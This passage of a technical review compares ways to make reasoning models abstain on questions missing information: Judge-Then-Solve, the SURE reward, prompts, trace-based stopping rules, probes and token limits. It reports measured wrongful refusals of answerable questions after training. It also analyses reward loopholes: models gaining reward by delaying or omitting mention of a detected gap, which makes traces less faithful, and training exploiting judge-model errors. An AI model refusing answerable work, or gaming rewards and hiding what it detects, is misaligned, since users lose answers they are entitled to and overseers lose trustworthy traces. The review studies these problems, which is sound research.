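Chen and colleagues chose the rule that keeps one confirming solution, and argue that competition problems need some reflection. That rule's small lead over the shortest rule may be due to chance. They then tested the chosen version on easier and harder sets.

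| Test | Accuracy | Tokens | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9% → 96.8% | 742 → 382 | 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 94.8% → 96.0% | 773 → 417 | 46.1% |
| MATH500 | 93.0% → 92.8% | 2,408 → 1,331 | 44.7% |
| GPQA | 59.6% → 59.1% | 3,228 → 2,086 | 35.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% → 43.3% | 9,481 → 5,155 | 45.6% |

The paper's main result is a 48.6% reduction in tokens on MATH500, but its token counts give 44.7%. The 48.6% figure matches ASDIV, the elementary-school set, so someone probably copied it from the wrong row. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because the retrained model used a little over half as many tokens on school problems and lost almost no accuracy. On AIME, it solved one fewer problem out of 30.

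The retrained model still writes more than an easy question needs. On ASDIV it used 382 tokens, while Llama 3.3 70B used 166 and was about one percentage point less accurate. It averaged 2.0 solutions per problem on ASDIV and GSM8K, 1.9 on MATH500 and 1.7 on GPQA and AIME, so it learned to solve a problem and check the answer about once, whatever the difficulty. Better retraining would teach it to check less on school problems, where errors are less likely, and more on competition problems.

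More recent methods try to adjust for difficulty. *SuCo* (ICML 2026) first trains a model on traces that are short but sufficient, and the standard for sufficiency rises with the question's difficulty. It then applies reinforcement learning that penalises both too much thinking and too little. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also begins with concise traces, and removes the summary that reasoning models often write between the trace and the final answer. It then uses GRPO with a reward for correctness and an adaptive length penalty.

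Chen and colleagues' procedure can't be applied directly to questions with missing premises. It discards every response without a correct answer, so these questions would contribute no training examples. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the shorter traces made QwQ more or less likely to abstain.

### Judging the question before solving it

Gu and colleagues designed their method, Judge-Then-Solve, for models that notice a question is missing information but answer anyway. The model must begin its trace with a short assessment that lists what the question gives and asks for, states whether the given information is enough, and judges the question answerable or unanswerable. If the model concludes that the question is unanswerable, it must end the trace at once and explain what is missing. Otherwise, it reasons as usual.

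One of their examples is a missing-premise question about a pizza. Jenny gives a third of it to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices herself, and the question asks for the number of slices left. The model lists these facts, notes that it can't convert the fractions into slices because the total number of slices is missing, concludes that the question is unanswerable, and stops.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns the format from 1,091 example responses that GPT-5.2 wrote. GPT-5.2 knew in each case whether the question was answerable and, if so, what the answer was. The second stage is GRPO on Fan and colleagues' questions, with eight attempts at each question. The reward for each attempt is the sum of four terms:

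- **Format:** 1 if the response has the required structure, including the immediate stop after "unanswerable", and 0 otherwise.
- **Consistency:** 1 if the final response fits the model's own judgement, and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer still earns this point if the model had judged the question answerable.
- **Task:** 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, 0 for a wrong answer or for answering an under-specified question, and −1 for abstaining on a well-defined question. This term counts only if the response has earned both the format and the consistency points.
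- **Length:** a bonus or penalty of at most 0.1, which applies only when the model fails.

The length term compares a failed response with the other failures of the same kind in the batch. If L is its length, and L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest, then

ℓ = (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min).

A response that answers an under-specified question gets a length term of 0.2 × (0.5 − ℓ), so shorter failures score higher. For example, three such responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens have ℓ values of 0, 0.25 and 1, and get +0.10, +0.05 and −0.10. The term has the opposite sign when the model gets a well-defined question wrong, because the researchers want it to think a little longer in that case. Successful responses get no length term, to avoid disturbing behaviour that already works.

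The length term gives the same reward for abstaining after 3,000 tokens as after 300. The pressure to abstain quickly comes mainly from the format term, which requires the trace to end as soon as the model judges the question unanswerable.

### Results against plain GRPO

To measure how much the format and the extra terms add, Gu and colleagues also trained both models with plain GRPO. The main description gives this baseline only the task reward and no example responses, but an appendix also mentions a small length term. The table shows the results on under-specified questions from Fan and colleagues' sets and four parts of AbstentionBench.

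| Model | Training | Detection | Abstention | Abstention given detection | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 2,606 |
| | Plain GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 1,765 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 349 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 2,839 |
| | Plain GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1,200 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 343 |

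Plain GRPO nearly tripled the abstention rate of both models and also shortened their responses, even though its main reward does not depend on length. Judge-Then-Solve raised the DeepSeek model's abstention rate by another 36 points and cut its response length by a further 80%. It raised the Qwen model's abstention rate by another 9 points.

The near-perfect rates of abstention given detection are partly a result of the design, which requires the model to write its verdict first and stop if the verdict is "unanswerable". This makes detecting the gap and abstaining almost the same act, so the detection rate is now more informative. For Qwen, it was only 3.5 points higher than with plain GRPO. Out of 1,000 under-specified questions, the retrained Qwen model would still answer 276, including 271 where it failed to detect that anything was missing.

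Further experiments tested the effects of the judging format and the length term separately. With example responses and the length term but no judging format, the DeepSeek model abstained on 61.1% of the questions. With the format but no length term, it abstained on 79.7%, and with both on 88.5%. The format therefore seems to matter more than the length term in that model. The corresponding rates for Qwen hardly differ, at 69.2%, 67.7% and 72.4%. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so gaps of a few points could be due to random variation between training runs.

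### A penalty for refusing

Song and colleagues gave no penalty for refusing an answerable question. Under their reward, a model should abstain when q, its estimate of the probability that the question is unanswerable, exceeds p/(1 + p), where p is its chance of being right if there is an answer. The task reward of Gu and colleagues subtracts a point for a wrongful refusal, which raises this threshold. The average rewards are

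abstaining: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

answering: (1 − q)p.

Abstaining is better when 2q − 1 > (1 − q)p, which rearranges to

q > (1 + p) / (2 + p).

| Chance of solving it if answerable (p) | Threshold without the penalty | Threshold with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

With the penalty, a model should refuse only if it assigns a probability above one half to the question being unanswerable, however hard the question is. The format and consistency terms hardly affect this, because a model can earn both rewards whether it answers or abstains.

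The penalty also changes how GRPO trains the model on solvable questions. If eight attempts produce two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, their rewards are now 1, 0 and −1 respectively, and the average over the eight attempts is 0. Training then encourages the right answers, discourages the abstentions and has no direct effect on the wrong answers.

After plain GRPO, the DeepSeek model wrongly refused 0.6% of well-defined questions and Qwen refused 1.0%. After Judge-Then-Solve, the rates were 7.6% and 5.3%. Both methods use the same task reward, so the reward doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is the training on example responses, since after that stage alone the DeepSeek model refused 11.1% of well-defined questions and Qwen refused 23.2%. Reinforcement learning reduced these rates but didn't eliminate the problem. Another possible cause is that the model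 has to judge a question before trying to solve it, so an attempted solution can't correct a mistaken judgment that facts are missing.

### The real loss on answerable questions

Gu and colleagues report that correctness on well-defined questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model, which they describe as a mild trade-off. However, they removed abstentions before judging correctness, so 86.8% is the share of answered questions that the model got right. Their Qwen results confirm this. After training on the example responses alone, Qwen answered 76.8% of the questions and scored 89.0% on correctness, which would be impossible if both were shares of all the questions. Multiplying the share answered by the correctness score gives the share of all well-defined questions that a model got right.

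| Model | Training | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 100.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 1,687 |
| | Plain GRPO | 99.4% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 1,770 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 92.4% | 86.8% | 80.2% | 845 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 2,659 |
| | Plain GRPO | 99.0% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 1,694 |
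| | Judge-Then-Solve | 94.7% | 93.4% | 88.4% | 810 |

The DeepSeek model therefore lost almost 12 points, more than twice the reported loss, and Qwen lost 9. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often users ask under-specified questions. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, the DeepSeek model does better with Judge-Then-Solve than without retraining once about 14% of questions are under-specified, and better than with plain GRPO once about 21% are. The share might well be lower in a school arithmetic app, which would make plain GRPO the better choice.

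Gu and colleagues argue that in medicine an unsupported answer can do more harm than an unnecessary refusal, which would lower these break-even points. They report only averages over all their question sets, so the loss on the medical questions is unknown.

Judge-Then-Solve also halved the length of the DeepSeek model's responses to well-defined questions and cut the length of Qwen's by 70%. This is surprising, because the only length term for these questions favours longer responses. Adding the length term to plain GRPO lengthened the DeepSeek model's responses to these questions from 1,770 tokens to 2,180, but shortened Qwen's. The effect of a length term that applies only to failures is hard to predict.

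Plain GRPO on missing-premise questions shortened Qwen's responses to hard problems without reducing the number that either model solved. The researchers gave both models 450 difficult competition problems and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. Qwen solved 86.9%, compared with 86.4% before training, and the DeepSeek model solved 77.8%, compared with 76.7%. These gains are only two and five problems, so the safe conclusion is that training did no harm. Qwen's responses were a fifth shorter, at about 35,000 tokens, and a judge model counted 40% fewer passages of unproductive self-doubt. Practice at recognising unanswerable questions may therefore reduce some overthinking on answerable ones. The researchers do not report this test for Judge-Then-Solve, where the loss on well-defined questions was much larger.

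### Penalising what follows the first mention

Tsvilodub and colleagues leave the model free to reason in any format. Their reward, which they call SURE (for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency"), penalises the part of the trace that comes after the model first states that something is missing. If n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the position of the first such sentence, then

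reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. The judge model that the researchers used to find detections in traces, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, also finds k.

Suppose sentence 10 of a model's trace about James states that the sprint length is missing. If the model abstains after 40 sentences, the redundant share is 30/40 and the reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences, the redundant share is 2/12 and the reward is 0.917. The table adds three other responses to the same question.

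| Response to an unanswerable question | k | n | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices early, stops soon, abstains | 10 | 12 | 0.917 |
| Notices early, continues, abstains | 10 | 40 | 0.625 |
| Notices late, abstains | 30 | 40 | 0.875 |
| Notices early, continues, gives an answer | 10 | 40 | 0.125 |
| Never mentions the gap, gives an answer | – | 40 | 0.500 |

The third row shows that a model can raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, without writing any less. This loophole is even wider in practice because the judge reads only the first 1,000 tokens of each trace, to save computation. If it finds no mention there, the penalty is zero, so a model that first mentioned the gap after that point and then abstained would get the full reward of 1.

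A model could raise its reward by delaying the first mention, k, so Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether this happened. In the three models with about 4 billion parameters, the first mention stayed in roughly the same place while the total length fell. In the fourth, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first mention moved earlier. So the models did not raise their reward by delaying k, at least over 50 to 200 training steps.

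In the last two rows of the table, a model that answers anyway gets a higher reward if it never mentions the gap. Training could therefore teach some models to leave the gap out of the trace, making the trace a less reliable guide to what they have detected. The researchers do not report testing for this.

### Answerable questions under the same reward

The judge sets k the same way for answerable questions. Usually the trace contains no statement that information is missing, so the penalty is zero, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, whatever the length. If the model wrongly says in sentence 5 of 40 that a fact is missing and then solves the problem, the 35 sentences that contain the solution count as redundant and the reward drops to 0.5625. This discourages false alarms, but a model that doubts, rereads the question and gets the right answer then earns little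 more than one that confidently gets it wrong.

By this logic, training should barely shorten traces for answerable questions, yet their average length fell from 1,055 tokens to 689. With a reward for accuracy alone, the average was 1,068, so the efficiency term must be responsible for the drop. The judge may have raised false alarms in long traces, which would make the term penalize length in general. The model could also have carried over the habit of stopping early from unanswerable questions to answerable ones.

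About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the reward has no extra penalty for wrongful refusals. So if we ignore the efficiency term, a model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would earn the most reward by refusing them all.

### Comparison with a plain length penalty

The researchers trained the same four models with two simpler rewards. One depends only on accuracy. The other also deducts 0.0001 for every token after the first 200, or after the first 512 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a 4,096-token trace from one of the smaller models loses about 0.39. The table shows the average trace length and the change in accuracy on answerable questions.

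| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

The plain length penalty shortened traces the most, almost to the free allowance, but lowered accuracy three times as much as SURE did. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* similarly says that length rewards in GRPO often lower accuracy, make training unstable or slower, and need careful tuning.

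The length penalty and the accuracy-only reward both increased abstention more than SURE did. On AbstentionBench, excluding questions about opinions and false premises, the three smaller models abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions before training, 77% after SURE, 84% after the length penalty and 85% after the accuracy-only reward. On the answerable questions in the same group, SURE kept accuracy at 72%, while the accuracy-only reward lowered it to 69% and the length penalty to 64%. The simpler rewards seem to have made the models more willing to refuse in general. SURE's main advantage over the accuracy-only reward is that its traces on unanswerable questions are about half as long.

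The paper reports the gain in abstention as 12.8% in the abstract and 0.175 (17.5 percentage points) in the results. The 12.8% can't be the 17.5-point gain expressed relative to the original rate, because that would give a number above 17.5%. The two figures most likely average different things. The abstract refers to training with SURE, while the passage with 0.175 begins by describing all three rewards. The simpler rewards raised abstention more than SURE did on AbstentionBench, so an average over all three would be higher. The paper doesn't confirm this explanation, but 12.8 points is the safer figure for SURE alone.

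Tsvilodub and colleagues also argue that SURE keeps reasoning length flexible. When the prompt called a task very important, the SURE models wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions and 134 more on answerable ones, while the models trained with the length penalty added 103 and 91. But the length-penalty models started from much shorter traces, and on answerable questions their traces grew by about a third, compared with about a fifth for SURE.

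Longer SURE training may also reduce accuracy. On GSM8K questions, Phi-4-mini-reasoning answered 92.2% correctly after 100 steps and 72.9% after 200. Qwen3-4B went from 95.4% after 20 steps to 76.2% after 200, and Nvidia's Nemotron model fell by a similar amount. If these figures are comparable, the extra training lowered accuracy by about 20 points, far more than the average loss of 3. But the later scores resemble the averages over both benchmarks, so the figures may come from different sets of questions. The paper doesn't discuss the drop.

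### What the three remedies cost

The table compares the effects on answerable and unanswerable questions. The length and accuracy figures for shortened solutions come from MATH500, and the Judge-Then-Solve accuracies are shares of all well-defined questions.

| Remedy | Model | Tokens, answerable | Accuracy, answerable | Abstention, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened solutions | QwQ-32B-Preview | 2,408 → 1,331 | 93.0% → 92.8% | Not tested |
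| Judge-Then-Solve | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,687 → 845 | 91.8% → 80.2% | 18.6% → 88.5% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2,659 → 810 | 97.5% → 88.4% | 21.1% → 72.4% |
| SURE | Four models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 1,055 → 689 | 3 points lower | About 13 points higher |

Judge-Then-Solve has by far the largest effect on abstention and the largest loss on answerable questions. Its effect on abstention is larger than SURE's partly because the models in the SURE experiment already had a prompt that warned them about missing information. They therefore abstained much more often before training and had less room to improve.

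SURE's reported loss of 3 points may also understate the real loss. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe the measure as the accuracy of "provided answers", which could leave out refusals, as the Judge-Then-Solve figures do. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B wrongly abstained at a rate of 18.4% after SURE training. They don't give the rate before training, so it isn't clear how much of this SURE caused.

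The methods also differ in their training requirements. Chen and colleagues' method needs an answer key and ten sampled responses per problem, but no judge model to score responses during training. Gu and colleagues report about eight hours of reinforcement learning on eight Nvidia H200 processors, or 64 GPU-hours, plus calls to GPT-4o to score every response. SURE took 45 to 648 GPU-hours per model, though better settings would reduce the highest figure to about 360. The plain length penalty took 32 to 201 GPU-hours.

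Relying on a judge model is risky because training can exploit the judge's mistakes. For SURE, the same Qwen model judged responses in both training and evaluation, so a response style that fooled it would appear as a gain in the results. The judge that Gu and colleagues used to evaluate abstention agreed with human labels 96% of the time. They repeated the evaluation with three random seeds but trained each configuration only once, so the repeats don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

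None of the retrained models has more than 32 billion parameters, and the only model retrained in the study of easy questions dates from 2024. Nobody has compared Judge-Then-Solve and SURE by training the same model with each. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest doing this in future work, and also testing whether SURE works better when the model first learns from examples of correct abstention.

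## Prompts and early stopping without retraining

Most people who use a reasoning model can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions, stop it partway through the trace, or withhold its answer. Anyone can write a prompt or set a token limit. Monitoring the trace requires a provider that shows it, and using a probe requires access to the model's activations.

### Telling the model to check first

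Gu and colleagues compared their training method, Judge-Then-Solve, with a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. If anything was missing or ambiguous, the model had to say so. Otherwise, it had to answer in as few tokens as possible. The table compares the prompt with plain GRPO training. Accuracy is the share of all well-defined questions the model answered correctly, counting refusals as failures.

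| Model | Method | Abstention, under-specified | Tokens, under-specified | Accuracy, well-defined | Tokens, well-defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% | 1,687 |
| | Prompt | 52.7% | 715 | 88.7% | 1,047 |
| | Plain GRPO | 52.7% | 1,765 | 89.8% | 1,770 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% | 2,659 |
| | Prompt | 65.8% | 960 | 92.9% | 1,440 |
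| | Plain GRPO | 63.6% | 1,200 | 95.1% | 1,694 |

The prompt raised abstention about as much as plain GRPO did, and the responses were shorter. It also lowered accuracy on well-defined questions by 3 points for the DeepSeek model and almost 5 for Qwen. The researchers report 94.0% for Qwen, but that figure excludes refusals. The instruction to use as few tokens as possible may have caused some of the drop in accuracy, and it could also explain much of the reduction in length. The experiment didn't test the two instructions separately.

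The prompt mainly changed what the models did after noticing that information was missing. When the DeepSeek model noticed, it abstained 93% of the time, up from 41%, but its detection rate rose only from 45% to 57%. With the prompt, it would still answer 473 of 1,000 under-specified questions, 435 of them without noticing that anything was missing.

For Qwen, the prompt is competitive with retraining. Compared with the prompt, retraining with Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention on under-specified questions by 6.6 points but lowered accuracy on well-defined ones by 4.5 points. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, retraining gives better results only when more than about 40% of questions are under-specified. For the DeepSeek model, which detected far more gaps after retraining, the threshold is about 19%.

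### Why some prompts barely work

Other prompts have had much weaker effects. Xie, Wang and colleagues (*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, 2026) tested two prompts on twelve open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One told the models to answer only if they were confident and otherwise to say "I am not sure." The other asked them to approach the problem critically and explain what was wrong if it was unreasonable. On three of the four sets of unanswerable mathematics questions, neither prompt changed the average abstention rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. On the fourth, based on MMLU, abstention rose from 0.5% to 12% with the confidence prompt and 15% with the critical one. The confidence prompt also lowered accuracy on the complete MMLU questions by 5 percentage points.

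Wording may explain much of the difference. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used in all their tests explicitly mentions missing information and allows "I don't know" as a reply. Four of their models were also among the twelve, and with this prompt those four abstained on an average of 65% of a sample from Unanswerable Math Word Problems. With the confidence prompt, the twelve models averaged 10% on another sample from the same collection. Even if the other eight had never abstained, the four could have averaged at most 30%.

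The samples were not identical, and the studies counted abstentions differently, so this is not a controlled comparison. It still suggests that a prompt should specifically mention missing facts instead of asking for caution in general.

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that describes the kinds of question a model should not answer definitively. The prompt raised abstention on AbstentionBench for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, without significantly increasing wrongful refusals. They consider it useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

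Tsvilodub and colleagues' results support that doubt. The small reasoning models they tested still answered many unanswerable questions even when the prompt warned of missing information. Telling the models that a task was very important made their traces longer, regardless of the wording.

### Stopping when doubts accumulate

An operator can monitor the trace and stop it, rather than relying on the model to stop when it expresses doubt. Xie and colleagues developed two rules that count phrases such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". Both use the same three steps.

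1. **Build a list of phrases.** The researchers collected traces from four models on 200 GSM8K questions and on copies with the context removed. They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of trace apart from phrases of two to four words. Of the 740 phrases that proved consistently useful, they kept 102 that express impossibility, speculation or missing information.
2. **Calibrate on complete questions.** The operator runs the chosen model on questions that have answers and records how often the phrases occur. This step needs no unanswerable questions, which is an advantage because nobody can foresee every way in which users will leave something out.
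3. **Monitor new traces.** The program checks every 250 tokens and stops the model if the phrases have become unusually frequent.

The researchers left out generic words such as "maybe" and "wait". Adding them did not consistently improve results and sometimes made the rules cut off reasoning on a larger number of complete questions, presumably because models also write these words when solving a problem normally.

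The rules differ in how they define "unusually frequent". The density rule, which the researchers call Maxwise, divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far:

u(t) = N(t) / t.

For each calibration trace, the method records the highest density at any check. With n calibration traces and a tolerated rate α of false stops, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With the study's 200 calibration traces and α = 5%, k is 191. If the threshold is 0.01, the model continues when there are two phrases after 250 tokens (a density of 0.008), but the program stops it when there are three (0.012).

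The density rule has a guarantee for new complete questions drawn from the same source as the calibration questions. The highest density of such a question is equally likely to take any rank among the 201 values, so the chance that it lies above the 191st is at most 10/201, or just under 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover how many unanswerable questions the rule will catch, or users who send different kinds of question.

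The other rule, called Renewal, looks at the gaps between phrases. If the calibration traces have an average gap of μ tokens with a standard deviation of σ, the program calculates

Z = (N(t) − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³),

which measures how far the count exceeds its expected value, in standard deviations. Suppose that μ and σ are both 500. After 1,000 tokens the expected count is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so five phrases give Z = 2.1 and six give 2.8. With four planned checks, the cut-off is about 2.2, so the program would stop the model at six. This calculation assumes that the gaps are independent and that the trace is long, so the researchers treat it as an approximation without an exact guarantee.

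### What the stopping rules catch

Xie and colleagues deliberately broke the condition for the guarantee by calibrating both rules on GSM8K and testing them mostly on other kinds of question. The table shows averages over the twelve models. A false stop is a stop on a complete question, and a catch is a stop on its broken counterpart.

| Test | Renewal, false stops | Renewal, caught | Density, false stops | Density, caught |
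|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one value removed | 3.8% | 69.8% | 5.4% | 70.9% |
| Unanswerable Math Word Problems | 2.9% | 46.8% | 5.5% | 48.7% |
| Competition problems from Fan and colleagues | 1.1% | 71.2% | 3.2% | 73.4% |
| MMLU mathematics, context removed | 0.8% | 66.4% | 2.6% | 75.3% |
| GPQA, context removed | 1.4% | 24.9% | 2.6% | 32.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, context removed | 4.8% | 24.6% | 6.0% | 31.3% |

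False stops stayed near or below the 5% target, even on questions unlike those in the calibration set. On the four mathematics tests, the density rule saved 41% to 70% of the tokens on broken questions, and Renewal saved 38% to 63%. Both detected fewer of the Unanswerable Math Word Problems, partly because many traces ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

The rules caught only about a quarter to a third of the broken questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Some of these questions can be answered without their context. GPT-5.4 Pro judged seven of the 50 broken GPQA questions it checked to be answerable. Leaving out those seven raised the density rule's catch rate only from 31% to 36%, so most of the shortfall has another cause. The multiple-choice format may be part of it, since a model can pick an option without writing any doubts.

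Any rule that reads only the trace has that weakness. The models that Gu and colleagues tested recognised the gap in only about half of the under-specified questions, and a phrase count can't stop a model that has expressed no doubts. Xie and colleagues say their rules work with proprietary models because the rules need only the text of the trace. But customers can't apply them when the provider hides the trace, as OpenAI does.

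After stopping the trace, the service still has to return "I don't know", ask the user for more information, or have the model summarise its doubts. Returning "I don't know" is simplest, but it loses the answer whenever the service wrongly stops a trace, and it doesn't tell the user what information is missing.

### Interrupting with a warning

Liu and colleagues interrupt the model but let it decide whether to abstain. At natural breaks in the trace, such as the word "wait", a linear probe uses the model's activations to estimate how likely the question is to be unanswerable. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a warning that the question may lack information, with instructions to make no assumptions and to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on a missing value. The system also gives the model a chance to end its reasoning early.

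The test used 284 unanswerable competition problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math and 284 answerable ones. The "before" figures in the table already include the prompt that allows "I don't know" as an answer.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable | Tokens, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 5,088 → 2,419 | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 4,878 → 2,247 | 69.7% → 67.3% |
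| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 3,820 → 2,621 | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 4,411 → 2,912 | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 3,713 → 2,311 | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The models that had abstained least improved the most, and no model lost more than seven of the 284 answerable problems. The method saved only 5% to 9% of the tokens on answerable problems, so it does little about ordinary overthinking. The models correctly explained the flaw in 84% to 88% of the abstentions, so some of the new refusals were correct but made for the wrong reason.

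The warning matters more than the early exit. With the early exit but no warning, all three models tested invented answers more often than with no intervention. For Qwen3-8B, the share of invented answers rose from 17% to 30%. Two existing early-exit methods had the same side effect. One of them, Dynasor-CoT, stops a model after it gives the same interim answer three times in a row. It shortened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's output on unanswerable problems more than Liu and colleagues' method did, but lowered the model's accuracy on answerable ones by 7 points.

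The probe needs labelled pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, and it may not transfer to other kinds of question. Xie and colleagues trained similar probes on GSM8K questions and used them to stop the model outright, whereas in the original method a false alarm only adds a warning and the model can still solve the problem. On the 52 complete competition problems from Fan and colleagues, the probes wrongly stopped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 16 and Qwen3-14B on 21. The density rule wrongly stopped them on two and three, respectively.

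An operator who can insert text into the trace but has no probe can interrupt the model at intervals and ask for an answer. If the model replies "I don't know", the system inserts the warning. In Liu and colleagues' tests on three models, this simpler trigger raised abstention to between 42% and 67%, compared with 61% to 75% for the probe.

### Choosing a refusal rate

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a simple way for an operator to set how often a model refuses, which prompts and warnings don't allow. The model answers every question, a separate program estimates its confidence in each answer, and the service withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the service refuse more often. The researchers measure the share of questions answered (coverage) and the share of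 those answers that are wrong (risk).

The tests covered three models, including the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, and three sets of factual questions. Without retraining, the threshold gave an average risk of about 31%, compared with 27% at the same coverage for TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards abstention. The full method, TAPS, retrains the models for accuracy before applying the threshold, which reduced the risk to 26%. This retraining doesn't use examples of abstention.

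A threshold gives more control than retraining because the operator can set the share of questions the model answers to any level by changing one number. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, that share varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight out of nine cases.

The method doesn't reduce overthinking, because the program can evaluate a response only after the model finishes it. One of the confidence estimates, semantic entropy, requires more computation, since it samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

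It may also fail on missing premises, which the factual tests don't cover. Suppose a model's answers to how far James runs all use an assumed sprint length of 60 metres. Every answer will be 540 metres, so the agreement between them will suggest high confidence and the service will return the invented total. The threshold would catch the problem only if the assumed length varied between answers.

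### Hard token limits

A token limit is the simplest control, and it caps the cost of each response. It also protects a provider from anyone who tries to run up its costs by sending ill-posed questions, which are easy to write but take a lot of compute to process.

A token limit can also cut off useful work. Phi-4-reasoning lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy on basic arithmetic under a limit of 1,024 tokens. To try to avoid such losses, Xie and colleagues set each model's limit to fit about 95% of its GSM8K calibration traces, then applied that limit to the other tests.

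| Test | Complete questions cut off | Broken questions cut off |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one value removed | 4.5% | 32.2% |
| Unanswerable Math Word Problems | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Competition problems from Fan and colleagues | 20.7% | 61.5% |
| MMLU mathematics, context removed | 12.9% | 39.9% |
| GPQA, context removed | 42.4% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, context removed | 23.7% | 10.9% |

The limit did little harm on easy questions but caught few broken ones. On the two expert-level tests, it cut off complete questions more often than broken ones because the complete questions needed long traces. Trace length is therefore a poor sign that a question is missing something, unless all the complete questions are about equally hard.

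The service must also decide what to do when a response reaches the limit. If it returns nothing, the user has waited without getting an answer. If it forces the model to answer, the model may invent one, as happened when Liu and colleagues removed their warning. A high limit is more useful as protection against the endless loops some models enter on unanswerable questions.

### A worked choice

Suppose a service using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B receives 1,000 questions, of which 900 are complete and mostly easy and 100 lack a needed fact. The next table gives estimated results for each option, where a good response is a correct answer or a justified refusal.

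The figures for no intervention and the prompt come from Gu and colleagues. The figures for the stopping rule come from Xie and colleagues, who tested Renewal on the same model. Renewal wrongly stopped 12 of 513 complete mathematics questions and caught 296 of the 513 broken ones. The estimates for the token limit and for the tokens saved by the stopping rule use averages over all twelve models.

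| Option | Good responses, 900 complete | Good responses, 100 incomplete | Total | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 826 | 19 | 845 | 1.78 million |
| Prompt | 799 | 53 | 852 | 1.01 million |
| Stopping rule | 807 | 58 | 865 | 1.65 million |
| Token limit | 772 | 27 | 799 | At most 1.78 million |

The totals for the prompt and the stopping rule are too close to rank, especially as the two studies used different questions. Their token savings differ much more. The prompt cuts total tokens by 43%, while the stopping rule saves almost nothing on complete questions, which account for 85% of tokens without either intervention. The prompt also makes the model say what is missing. For this service, the prompt is the better starting point.

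If a wrong answer could do serious harm, the service could use the stopping rule along with the prompt, as long as it can see the trace. It would need to recalibrate the rule on prompted responses, because the prompt changes how often the model writes about missing information. A token limit set well above the longest calibration trace would then stop only responses that loop.

The prompt produces more good responses than no intervention only if at least 8% of the questions are incomplete. At 2%, it would produce about 23 fewer good responses per 1,000, though it would still use about 40% fewer tokens. Operators who don't know this share can estimate it by reading a few hundred recent questions, then run the paired test described earlier with and without the prompt.
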